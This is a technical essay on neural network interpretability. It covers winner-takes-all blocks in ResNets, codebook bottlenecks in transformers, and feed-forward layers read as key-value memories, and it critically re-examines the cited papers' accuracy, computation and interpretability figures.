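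Since the formula changes nothing at t = 0, an ordinary trained network could be converted by starting from its finished weights and raising t during further training. The results in the table don't show how well that would work.

### Why larger blocks lose accuracy

Gripon and colleagues base their argument on the number of possible combinations of winners. With n feature maps in blocks of ℓ, each position has n/ℓ winners and ℓ^(n/ℓ) possible combinations. For 64 maps, that gives 8⁸ = 2²⁴ combinations at ℓ = 8 but only 64 at ℓ = 64, where the whole layer is a single block. With only 64 combinations available at a position, the layer must assign the same combination to many different image patches.

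This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy falls by 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.65 points on CIFAR-100 when the block size ℓ rises from 2 to 4, even though both sizes allow the same number of combinations. With 64 maps, 2³² = 4¹⁶, and the two counts are equal for any number of maps divisible by four.

Larger blocks reduce how many numbers the layer passes on. The winners keep their activations, so at each position a layer of 64 maps transmits 32 real numbers at ℓ = 2 and 16 at ℓ = 4. The next layer can use these values as well as the identities of the winners. Larger blocks may also be more difficult to train, since more units lose for each input and get no error signal once the competition is hard. The accuracy figures don't separate these two effects.

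A test on a much larger network suggests that large blocks do little harm if enough winners remain. In *Sparse is Enough in Scaling Transformers*, Jaszczur, Chowdhery and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer with about 800 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models. Its feed-forward layers process each position in a text separately, through a hidden layer of 4,096 units. The researchers divided each hidden layer into blocks and allowed only one non-zero unit per block. With blocks of 64 units, the model predicted text about as well as it did without this restriction, and with blocks of 128 it did slightly worse.

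Blocks of 64 leave 64 active units in that transformer, but only one per position in a ResNet layer with 64 maps. The transformer's remaining layers also stayed dense in this test, and a separate part of the network selected the winners, both of which may also contribute to the difference.

The same experiments give some support to the argument from combinations. Jaszczur and colleagues also tried a mixture of experts, which divides the hidden layer into a few large groups and activates one whole group at a time. It took about as long to run as the version with small blocks but predicted text less well. This may be because choosing one unit in each of many blocks allows far more combinations than choosing one whole group.

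### How much computation competition saves

Gripon and colleagues also want to reduce the computation needed to run networks. A layer with competition still has to compute all ℓ activations in a block to find the largest, but competition saves computation in the next layer, which can skip multiplications by zero.

The totals for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have the form a + b/ℓ, where a is the work that competition doesn't reduce and b is the work that it divides by the block size ℓ. At ℓ = 2, the totals fall by 38 and 34 percent, respectively. Because a doesn't shrink, the reductions can't exceed 77 and 67 percent, however large the blocks are.

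The ResNet-50 figures follow if we assume the usual version of the network for small images. This version consists of groups of three convolutions and adds each group's input to its output. It uses about 1,298 million multiplications. The second and third convolutions in the groups account for 872 million of these, and the reduction applies only to them. Blocks of two remove half of the 872 million, which is 34 percent of the total.

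On the same count, blocks of 4, 8 and 64 save 50, 59 and 66 percent of the original work. Increasing ℓ from 2 to 4 saves another 17 percent of the original work and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.65 points. Increasing it from 4 to 8 saves only another 8 percent and lowers accuracy by 6.12 points. For this network, blocks larger than four therefore save too little work to justify the loss of accuracy.

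The ResNet-18 figures rest on a faulty count. Gripon and colleagues give a total of 5,070,848 multiplications without competition, but the usual ResNet-18 needs 555,417,600, about 110 times as many. Counting a filter that reads 64 input maps as if it read only one gives exactly their number. If, by analogy with ResNet-50, competition reduces multiplications only in the second convolution of each two-convolution group, then blocks of two save 27 percent of the full count, and the limit is 54 percent.

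Another problem with the comparison is that ordinary networks also contain zeros. Jaszczur and colleagues start from the observation that ReLUs already produce many of them. Hardware that can skip the zeros in a competing network could also skip those after a ReLU, so counting every multiplication in the ordinary network exaggerates the benefit of competition. The fixed number of winners per block does make the saving predictable, which an ordinary ReLU layer can't guarantee.

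Jaszczur and colleagues reduce the computation into and out of the hidden layer by choosing the winning units before computing the activations. A small additional network, the controller, uses the layer's input to pick one unit per block, and the model never loads the other units' weights. This reduced the time to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) from 0.160 to 0.093 seconds.

The faster method makes the winner harder to interpret. In *DecisiveNets*, a unit wins because it has the largest activation in its block, so its filter and its competitors' filters explain the choice. In the transformer, the controller's weights determine the choice, and the selected unit need not have the largest activation. An explanation based only on that unit's incoming weights would leave out the reason it was selected.

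### How close the result is to an associative memory

*DecisiveNets* calls its trained networks deep associative memories. Like Gripon and Berrou's memory, they use winner-takes-all and block codes, but their weights are learned real numbers instead of on/off links, and their winning units pass on their activations instead of ones. These networks achieve only part of the conversion, the sparse activations.

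Small blocks make it impossible to finish the conversion by simply linking every two units in neighbouring layers that win together. With ℓ = 4, each unit wins a quarter of the time if all units win equally often. If winners in neighbouring layers were independent, a given pair would win together once in 16 patterns on average. After only 100 patterns, 99.8 percent of the links would be on, and every unit in the next layer would get almost the same count.

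Real winners are not independent, so some links might take much longer to appear. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each supplying many positions, so even rare combinations have many chances to occur. The block memory avoids this problem by using large blocks, such as the 256-unit blocks in Gripon and Berrou's network. The networks in *DecisiveNets* already lose accuracy at ℓ = 4, so the blocks that keep them accurate are much too small for the memory's storage rule.

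Dropping the winners' values is a more realistic step, and Srivastava and colleagues tested it for one layer in their 2014 paper. They took networks trained in the ordinary way and gave each image a binary code, with a 1 for each active unit in the last hidden layer and a 0 for each of the others. To classify a new image, they found the training images with the most similar codes and chose the most common label among them.

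Using the lookup instead of the network's own output layer hardly changed accuracy on handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, a network of competing units made 142 errors with its output layer and 154 with the lookup. A ReLU network made 161 and 158. Accuracy fell more on harder tasks, as the table of error rates shows. The ImageNet rows come from two different networks and count an answer as correct if the right class is among the top five.

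| Collection | Network's own output | Lookup with real values | Lookup with on/off codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 9.63% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.49% | 37.54% | 43.63% |
| ImageNet, first network | 19.2% | not reported | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, second network | 13.5% | not reported | 20.38% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that discarding the values causes a drop of 1.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.26 on CIFAR-100, comparing the codes with the units' sums before the competition. Compared with the values the layer passes on, the drop is 1.73 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 on CIFAR-100. Srivastava and colleagues expect the gap to close as networks improve. The second ImageNet network has a smaller gap than the first, but two networks are little evidence for a trend.

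The identities of the winners therefore hold most of the information needed for these tasks. The experiment changes only the last hidden layer, while every earlier layer still passes on real values. A network that discarded those values at every layer could lose much more, because each layer would have to work from the reduced output of the one before.

Even sparse activations can produce long explanations. A filter in ResNet-18 usually covers three by three positions. If its input has 64 maps in blocks of two, up to 288 winners contribute to a single activation, and with 512 maps up to 2,304 do. Blocks of four halve these numbers. Each contribution is the product of a real-valued activation and a real-valued weight, so a list of winners doesn't show which ones mattered.

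Gripon and colleagues also counted how often each feature map wins, by layer and by class. These counts can show that a map is associated with a class, but a win may still be weak evidence about the class of a single image. Suppose a map wins for 90 percent of dog images and for half of all others. If dogs make up a tenth of the images, seeing that map win raises the probability of a dog from 10 to about 17 percent. The network has to combine many winners to reach a confident answer, and the counts don't include the weights that determine how it combines them.

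Single decisions are even harder to trace in later networks that choose the winner at random. *Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (Panousis, Antoniadis and Chatzis, 2022) uses the softmax weights as probabilities to draw one winner from each block. With activations of 2.0 and 1.5, the first unit wins 62 percent of the time and the second 38 percent. The paper applies this rule separately at each position of a convolutional layer, as does *DISCOVER* (2023), which aims to make vision networks interpretable. Panousis and colleagues point out that the same input can take different paths through such a network, so a list of winners from one run may not hold for the next.

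Gripon and colleagues leave understanding their networks' decisions to future work. In slides from March 2021, Gripon still lists better explainability as a research direction.

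## Forcing hidden states to be sums of stored vectors

Unlike the work of Gripon and colleagues, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) starts from a pretrained language model and inserts codebooks at many places in it. A codebook is a fixed list of learned vectors, called codes, and the network can pass on only the sum of a few of them. Tamkin and colleagues then train the whole network further to predict text under this restriction.

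A codebook is a small associative memory. Its cue is the activation vector at that point in the network, and it returns the stored vectors most similar to that cue. We can list everything a codebook stores, which was impossible for the block memory. But the links between one codebook and the next are still ordinary dense weights.

### From an activation to a code

A transformer keeps a running sum of vectors for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that sum. Some layers are feed-forward layers, and others are attention layers, which have several heads that bring in information from earlier tokens. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of each attention head, each feed-forward layer, or both. The codebooks change only what the layers add to the residual stream.

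For an activation vector a and codes c₁, c₂ and so on, the codebook works in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between a and every code, (a · cᵢ)/(|a||cᵢ|).
2. Select the k codes with the highest similarity.
3. Output the sum of those k codes in place of a.

With k = 1 and the three codes (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2), the activation (3,1) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.32 to the codes, so the codebook outputs (2,0). It also outputs (2,0) for (3,−1) and, because cosine similarity ignores length, for (30,10). For (3,2), it outputs (1,1), which has the highest similarity, 0.98.

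Further training minimizes the usual next-token prediction loss plus a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the activation and the codebook's output. Without the reconstruction loss, codes can keep getting longer during training, because their length doesn't affect which one wins. In the example, the reconstruction loss for (3,1) is 1, and a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the winning code from (2,0) to (2.1, 0.1). The reconstruction loss adjusts only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that stopping it from changing the rest of the network was important for preserving the network's abilities.

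Selecting a code is a discrete choice, so it has no useful gradient. The method uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which sends the prediction error back to earlier layers as if the codebook had passed on the activation unchanged. Codes that aren't selected for an input get no error signal from it.

### A task with known states

In ordinary text, nobody knows which features a network should represent. Tamkin and colleagues therefore generated sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten equally likely successors. The model receives the digits one at a time, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It has to work out the current state from the digits and learn which states can follow.

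The table shows results for a transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer. The last column is the share of transitions in generated sequences that the machine allows.

| Codebooks on | k | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
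| Attention and feed-forward | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

The number of codes per codebook also varies between these models, from 2,000 to 20,000, so k is not the only difference.

With codebooks everywhere and k = 1, next-digit accuracy falls by about one point, but a third of the valid transitions disappear. Accuracy understates the damage because the successor is random, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. A model can also keep the same top guess while giving more probability to forbidden digits, which then turn up when it generates a sequence. The loss shows the damage more clearly. At least 1.15 per digit is unavoidable because of the random choice among ten successors. The original model's loss is 1.179 and the k = 1 model's is 1.269, so the avoidable part has at least quadrupled.

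The codes of this k = 1 model are easy to interpret. In the feed-forward layers after the first, some codes are active only on the second digit of one state, such as the 0 of state 40. Others respond to a specific state followed by a specific digit. There are 686 such combinations, but a layer's output has only 128 numbers, so the original layer would have to use superposition to represent them all.

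Tamkin and colleagues measured each code's precision in identifying its state, meaning the share of the code's activations that occur in that state. They compared each code with the most precise neuron for the same state, using a threshold at which the neuron activated on as many of the state's occurrences as the code did. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, compared with 70.5 percent for the neurons.

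The 97.1 percent figure for code precision comes from the model that lost a third of its valid transitions. The versions with k = 16 or k = 128 behave much more like the original, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report code precision for them. With 128 active codes, a state could be spread over many of them.

Later layers also have fewer codes that respond to a single state. States that share a code tend to have similar predictions for the next digit, which suggests that the network merges states once only the prediction matters. Merging may cause some of the invalid transitions, because states with similar successors can still differ in a few of them.

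### The cost in a language model

In the larger test, Tamkin and colleagues took a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they gave the same articles to an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

| Model | Codebooks on | k | Next-token accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | Nothing | – | 50.52% | 2.41 |
| 160M | Nothing | – | 46.75% | 2.72 |
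| 410M | Attention | 8 | 46.68% | 2.74 |
| 410M | Attention | 64 | 48.44% | 2.55 |
| 410M | Feed-forward | 100 | 42.47% | 3.03 |
| 410M | Feed-forward, in 16 parts | 64 | 48.46% | 2.57 |

In the last row, each feed-forward output is cut into 16 pieces with a codebook for each.

The model that Tamkin and colleagues interpret, with attention codebooks at k = 8, loses about as much performance as one would lose by switching to a model less than half the size, though they call the performance loss from codebooks modest. The model is also only partly converted, because its feed-forward layers still add unrestricted vectors to the residual stream.

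A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost much less accuracy. It scored 59.27 percent without codebooks, 57.91 percent with attention codebooks at k = 8, and 59.47 percent with feed-forward codebooks at k = 100. The drop in accuracy may grow with depth, or children's stories may need less information per token than Wikipedia.

The codebooks reduce the information in each head's output by a factor of about 11. Each of the model's 16 heads has its own codebook and outputs 64 numbers at 16 bits each, or 1,024 bits, while eight codes out of 10,000 carry 91 bits. Tamkin and colleagues instead compare the 91 bits with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers, which overstates the reduction as a factor of 180.

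Having a codebook per head also makes explanations long. With 24 layers, 16 heads and eight codes per head, 3,072 codes are active for every token, compared with 20 in the k = 1 model of the state machine. Tamkin and colleagues could recognize a meaning in most of the one-layer model's codes but found no recognizable meaning in many of the larger model's. The codebooks also add about 246 million stored numbers and halve the speed of text generation, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

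For codes that looked meaningful, such as one for years beginning with 2, Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns to find the matching text. On average, these codes were over 30 percent more precise than the best neurons. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the codes, because they chose the patterns to fit codes that already looked interpretable.

### Keeping the original weights fixed

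A codebook would explain the original network more directly if it could be fitted without changing that network. Tamkin and colleagues tried this by freezing the 410M model's weights and training only the codes of its attention codebooks. Training the codes to predict text gave a next-token accuracy of 31.22 percent, and training them only on reconstruction gave 28.35 percent. Training the weights as well as the codes gave 46.16 percent (46.68 percent in the main results).

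The small example suggests why frozen weights do so much worse. The activations (3,1) and (3,−1) both select the first code. If they are equally common, the reconstruction loss pulls that code towards their average, (3,0). Suppose a unit in the next layer applies a ReLU to the second number. It used to output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, but once the code replaces both activations, it outputs 0 for both. If the weights can change, an earlier layer can learn to produce (3,2) instead of (3,1), which selects the code (1,1), so the unit's outputs still differ.

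In a deep network these errors accumulate, because each layer receives the errors of all the layers before it and its weights were fitted to undistorted inputs. The reconstruction loss also penalizes errors equally in every direction, although some directions matter more for predicting text. That could explain the lower of the two frozen results, but the order is reversed in the one-layer story model, where reconstruction alone gave 51.73 percent and the prediction loss gave 47.08 percent. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune these trials exhaustively, so better settings might narrow the gap.

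Training everything thus raises accuracy partly by changing what the network computes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this means interpreting a new network instead of the original one. The new network does retain something from the original, since the same procedure from random weights reached only 38.53 percent. But a readable code in the converted model could represent a distinction that the original never made, or made in a different layer. The frozen trials are better evidence about the original, but in them the codes preserve much less of its performance.

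### Swapping one code for another

A code can be active in a certain state without affecting the output. To test for an effect, Tamkin and colleagues took the k = 1 model of the state machine, replaced the active code with the code for a different state, and recomputed everything after it. If the codes determine the state, the model should predict the successors of the new state.

Swapping the state codes in the feed-forward layers removed most of the difference between the model's predictions and those for the new state, averaged over 500 random transitions. Swapping the codes for a state plus its following digit removed almost all of it. This is good evidence that the codes control the converted model's predictions.

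Changing a single feed-forward layer had much less effect, and so did changing all the attention layers. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the information is mainly stored across several feed-forward layers. This is plausible because, after one layer is changed, the residual stream still contains the other layers' contributions for the old state. A weak effect from changing one layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer lacks the information, since copies in other layers can make up for the change.

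In the language models, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage, and kept those that fitted a topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model generated text. In the Wikipedia model, replacing one of the eight active codes in each relevant codebook with the topic code raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5 to 47.5 percent. Replacing all eight with copies of the topic code raised it to 95 percent.

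The codes clearly influence the topic, but the measure is lenient. It counts a text as about football if it contains a word such as "league" or "player", and as about video games if it contains "game". The model would also never produce eight copies of one code by itself, so the 95 percent figure is weak evidence of what the code does in normal use.

### Later work with discrete codes

Later work has not clearly reduced the performance a network loses when it is given a readable discrete bottleneck. Most of it avoids the loss by keeping the continuous activations available.

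The closest later test is by Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They trained transcoders (wide sparse layers that imitate a feed-forward layer) with activations restricted to 0 or 1. One version uses the block code of Gripon and Berrou. When Quirke and colleagues put the transcoders into language models without retraining those models, the binary versions increased the prediction loss more than the real-valued versions did.

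The gain in readability was also doubtful. In a model with 135 million parameters, binary features scored higher on a simple average, but the advantage disappeared, and often reversed, when frequent features were given more weight. Some binary features were active on over half of all tokens and had no apparent meaning. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these features, and they don't recommend binary features for most purposes. However, in a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features scored higher even with the weighting, so the result may depend on model size.

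Their scores measure how well another language model can tell from a written description where a feature is active. One feature, described as responding to the verb "search", got a perfect score even though it was inactive on several occurrences of the word.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assigns one code to each word using activations recorded from frozen models. The codes help reconstruct a later layer's activations, but the reconstruction also uses the earlier layer's continuous activations, so the codes need not contain all the information needed. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) also learns its codes from a frozen model's activations. These methods don't reduce the model's accuracy because its predictions never pass through the codes.

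To test whether the codes matter, Garg and colleagues removed a code's direction from the vector that represents a sentence and measured the accuracy of a classifier that uses this vector. In one model, accuracy on movie reviews fell to 6 percent. The reviews have only two classes, so deleting the information should leave accuracy near 50 percent. At 6 percent, the removal had reversed most of the answers. Their codes had the largest effect in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

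*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses discrete codes differently, in a way that comes closer to a real associative memory. It adds a memory to models that process images and text. In the version analysed, each hidden state (the vector for one token inside the network) becomes 128 symbols, each with 16 possible values. Short runs of consecutive symbols select stored vectors, and the model adds a weighted combination of these vectors to its residual stream.

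The memory raised average benchmark scores from 47.25 to 47.93 in a 2-billion-parameter model and from 78.23 to 79.71 in a 30-billion-parameter one. The original path through the network stays in place, so the symbols can explain only what the memory contributes. When Zheng and colleagues looked up similar tokens by their symbols alone, they recovered 66 to 84 percent of the information about an image's content that the same lookup recovered from the full hidden states, after subtracting what could be predicted from position and image source alone. But using all 128 symbols worked 2 to 12 times as well as using the best single one, so a person can't read the content from one symbol at a time.

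In *Transformer-FSQ*, Szecsenyi, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that a discrete bottleneck can work while the rest of a pretrained model stays frozen. To save memory, they compress the information that attention stores about earlier tokens, and they train only the new encoder and decoder. Each code consists of many numbers, each rounded to one of 16 levels. The method never writes out the enormous grid of possible codes, so there is no list of stored items to inspect.

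In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) get readable programs out of a transformer, but they design it to be discrete and train it on algorithmic tasks instead of converting an existing language model.

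## Reading a language model's feed-forward layers as keys and values

A feed-forward layer outputs a sum of stored vectors, so we can describe it as a memory without changing any weights. The sum may include many vectors, however. Tamkin and colleagues had to retrain a language model to make its layers pass on sums of only a few.

### A layer as a sum over its hidden units

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights, applies a nonlinear function φ to each result, and multiplies the resulting activations by a second table. Let kᵢ be the weights into hidden unit i and vᵢ the weights out of it. Leaving out constants, the output is

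FF(x) = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

In this reading, kᵢ is a key and vᵢ is its value. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and the unit's activation, φ(x · kᵢ), sets how much of the value goes into the output.

Take a layer with three hidden units that uses ReLU and receives the input (1,2):

| Unit | Key | Match | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 3 | 3 | (1,0) | (3,0) |
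| 2 | (1,−1) | −1 | 0 | (0,3) | (0,0) |
| 3 | (−1,1) | 1 | 1 | (−1,2) | (−1,2) |

The contributions add up to (2,2). The usual calculation, which computes one output at a time, gives the same answer: 3×1 + 0×0 + 1×(−1) = 2 for the first and 3×0 + 0×3 + 1×2 = 2 for the second. For the input (3,1), the matches are 4, 2 and −2, so the first two units contribute and the output is (4,6).

Unlike the keys in the memory that Irie and colleagues described, these keys are weights that anyone with the model can read, and a layer has thousands of them instead of millions. But a key doesn't have to resemble any training example.

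The formula holds for any weights, including random ones, so it does not show that only a few units are active. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the share of hidden units that were inactive. In a model with 162 million parameters, it was about half at the start of training and soon rose to 82 percent. In Nemotron-H-8B, a fully trained model with 8 billion parameters, it was 92.7 percent. Training produced this sparsity, and other models may have less of it.

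The identity also does not give any key a meaning that a person could name. The first key in the example matches (1,2), (3,0) and (0,3) equally well, whatever those inputs represent. In real models, a single unit often activates for seemingly unrelated inputs, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes.

Most current language models use a gated version of the layer. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common type is SwiGLU, which Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral all use. Each hidden unit then has two vectors on the input side, uᵢ and gᵢ, and its activation is

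(x · uᵢ) × SiLU(x · gᵢ), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

The output is still an exact sum of activations times values, but activations can now be negative. If x · uᵢ is −2 and x · gᵢ is 1, the activation is −2 × SiLU(1) ≈ −2 × 0.73 = −1.46, so the layer subtracts 1.46 times the value. SiLU is zero only when its input is zero, so almost every unit contributes to the output, and any count of active units depends on the cut-off chosen.

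### What activates the keys of a trained model

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) popularized the key-value reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. They sampled ten of the 4,096 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, or 160 in total.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" computed each sampled key's activation on every prefix of every training sentence, where a prefix is the sentence up to some word. For each key, a graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.

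The students found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6 patterns per key. These patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as prefixes ending in the same word, while more of those in layers 10 to 16 were about a topic, such as television shows. Deleting the last word of a prefix also changed the activation less in the upper layers.

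Requiring a pattern to appear in only three of 25 prefixes is a lenient standard. Geva and colleagues argue that such a pattern would be unlikely to appear among random sentences, but a stricter test would use the 25 prefixes that best match a random key. Those prefixes might share patterns too, since a model tends to represent similar texts with similar vectors.

The 25 prefixes are also a tiny sample of what activates a unit. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10 to 50 percent of the units in a layer, so an average unit must be active for about the same share of inputs, which is at least 10 million positions in the training text. The annotators saw only the strongest matches, and the weaker ones may not follow the same pattern.

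Even a key's strongest matches can mix meanings. For one key in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes that match most strongly end in "press". Some of these are about pressing a button and others are about the news media, so the key matches a spelling more closely than a concept.

### What the values predict

If a key detects a pattern, its value might promote the word that usually follows it. To test this, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output table, which turns a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the key's best-matching prefix.

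In layers 1 to 10, a value's top-ranked word almost never matched the word that followed its key's best-matching prefix. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 percent. Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004 percent for a word drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a few words are far more common than the rest. Pairing each value with the best-matching prefix of a different key would show how much of the agreement comes from common words.

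Requiring one exact word after one prefix is a strict test, though. Geva and colleagues also took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single word and looked at the 50 best prefixes for each. For 46 of these values, the predicted word followed at least one of the 50 prefixes. Accuracy varied widely. A value that promoted "part" was right for 92 percent of its prefixes, while one that promoted "jail" was right for 4 percent.

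The values in the lower layers may still hold information despite the low agreement there. The test applies the table for the final output to every value, but Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent information differently. For example, a value in layer 3 could contain a signal that layer 8 uses but that has no direct effect on the next word.

Individual values explain little of what a whole layer does. For at least 68 percent of inputs, the top word in the layer's output differed from the top word of every one of its 4,096 values. In 60 percent of the matches, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of". Some matches could be coincidences, because the layer has thousands of values.

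Geva and colleagues also compared each layer's output with the residual stream. Adding the layer's output usually left the stream's top word unchanged. When the top word did change, it rarely became the layer's own top word and more often became a word that had ranked first in neither. They conjecture that some layers lower the score of the leading word so that another word overtakes it. Looking only at a layer's top word would miss this effect.

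The number of active units also makes the model's decisions hard to explain. Ten percent of a layer's 4,096 units is about 410, so the 16 layers together have at least 6,500 active units for a single token, more than twice the 3,072 active codes in the larger codebook model. But the key-value reading loses no accuracy, because it doesn't change the model.

### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

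Many researchers stopped reading individual units because of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a shift towards features spread over many units. Researchers often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations as a sum of a few learned vectors. The autoencoder needs extra training and copies the activations imperfectly, so it is worth using only if it is clearly easier to read than the original keys and values.

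In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this on five language models with SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for such features. They also tested a version of the original layer that keeps only the ten strongest activations, and a network with random weights. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3.1-8B.

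| Measure | Model | Sparse autoencoder | Original units | Ten strongest units | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | Gemma | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Description score | Llama | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Probing accuracy | Gemma | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Probing accuracy | Llama | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained | Gemma | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
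| Variance explained | Llama | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

For the description score, another language model briefly describes when a unit is active, then uses that description to judge 14 new texts. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can detect a property, such as sentiment, from a few units. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the layer's output that a method reproduces, and the original units reproduce all of it by definition.

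The original units and the autoencoder differ more clearly when both are compared with the random network. On Gemma, the original units' description score is only 0.03 above the random network's, while the autoencoder's is 0.10 above. Keeping only the ten strongest units removes most of this difference, but these units are easier to describe because they leave out most of what the layer does, reproducing only 16 percent of the variance.

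A more basic problem is that a judge who always answered "inactive" would beat every description score in the table. Exactly two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so this judge would be right 12 times out of 14 and score 0.86. The scores may still rank the methods correctly, but they don't show that the descriptions are good.

Other tests favour one side but don't settle much. The original units do better on a test of whether a feature for a simple property, such as words starting with S, has gaps that other features fill. But random weights do almost as well, so features can score well without any learned meaning. In another test, researchers try to change one fact about an entity, such as a country's capital, without changing the others. Both methods nearly always left the other facts alone, as an edit that changes nothing would, but they changed the intended fact in only about 1 percent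 of cases or fewer.

Ye and colleagues point out that the differences between methods are usually smaller than the variation across runs and settings. The description scores on Gemma have margins of about 0.25 either way, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

They also had one of their own team judge 50 features from each method on Gemma, without knowing which method produced each one. The annotator found a pattern in 14 of the original units and 15 of the autoencoder's features. "Nearly as interpretable" therefore means that about 70 percent of each set was uninterpretable. With samples of 50, the true rates could differ by more than 15 percentage points.

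This is very different from the result of Geva and colleagues, whose annotators found a pattern in every key. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one counted a pattern even if it appeared in only three of 25 texts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the keys themselves.

The comparison makes the original units a sensible starting point, since reading them requires no extra training and adds no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends learning as much as possible from them before turning to learned features, but acknowledges that a reasonably complete account of a model's behaviour still involves too many units for a person to interpret easily.

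### Whether a unit stores one association

Arithmetic allows a more direct test of what a single unit stores, because the same problem can be written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. If a unit stores one association, its role should stay the same in all three. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests this in three Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

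They looked for units that affect the answer by replacing one unit's activation with the activation it had on a problem with different numbers, then checking whether the probability of the correct answer changed. They ranked the units separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this left 784 units for addition. Replacing the activations of shared units with averages badly damaged the answers, while doing the same to equally many random units had little effect.

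Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random units corrected almost none.

The copied activations came from a run that had already solved the same problem, so together they could encode the answer even if each unit had several meanings. The experiment shows that the formats share units, but not that each unit stores one association.

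Naganna and colleagues sorted individual units into families according to what activated them or what followed from their activation. A unit might be associated with numbers in a certain range, or with answers that leave a certain remainder after division, and it could belong to several families. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 percent of the shared units in the largest model belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats. The figure was 53.9 percent for addition and between 20 and 25 percent for each of the other operations.

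This is much more agreement than chance would produce. Shuffling the labels gave an exact match for about 5 percent of the units in addition and 1 percent in subtraction. Units that didn't keep all of their families tended to keep some of them. For multiplication, the average overlap between two formats was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but shuffled labels gave 0.57 because some families are so common.

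A unit's role is therefore partly stable, but most of these units don't fit the description "one key, one association", even though arithmetic should be an easy case because the possible patterns are known in advance. Someone who labels a unit from symbolic sums alone would often miss part of what it does in a word problem.

### A model whose keys see one token at a time

*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the earlier reading because nobody can list the inputs that the keys match. Each vector that reaches a feed-forward layer mixes the current token with information that attention has brought in from the context. Researchers must therefore search through large amounts of text and label the best matches by hand, as Geva and colleagues did. The identity still holds, but this problem makes it hard to use.

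Their solution is a different architecture. In a standard transformer, attention first updates the residual stream, and the feed-forward layer then reads the result. In MemoryLLM, the two work in parallel:

X_(L+1) = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FF(X₀).

X_L is the residual stream at layer L, and X₀ contains the tokens' starting vectors, before any context is added. Every feed-forward layer receives X₀, rescaled separately for each layer. Each layer therefore computes the same activations and output for a given token in every sentence.

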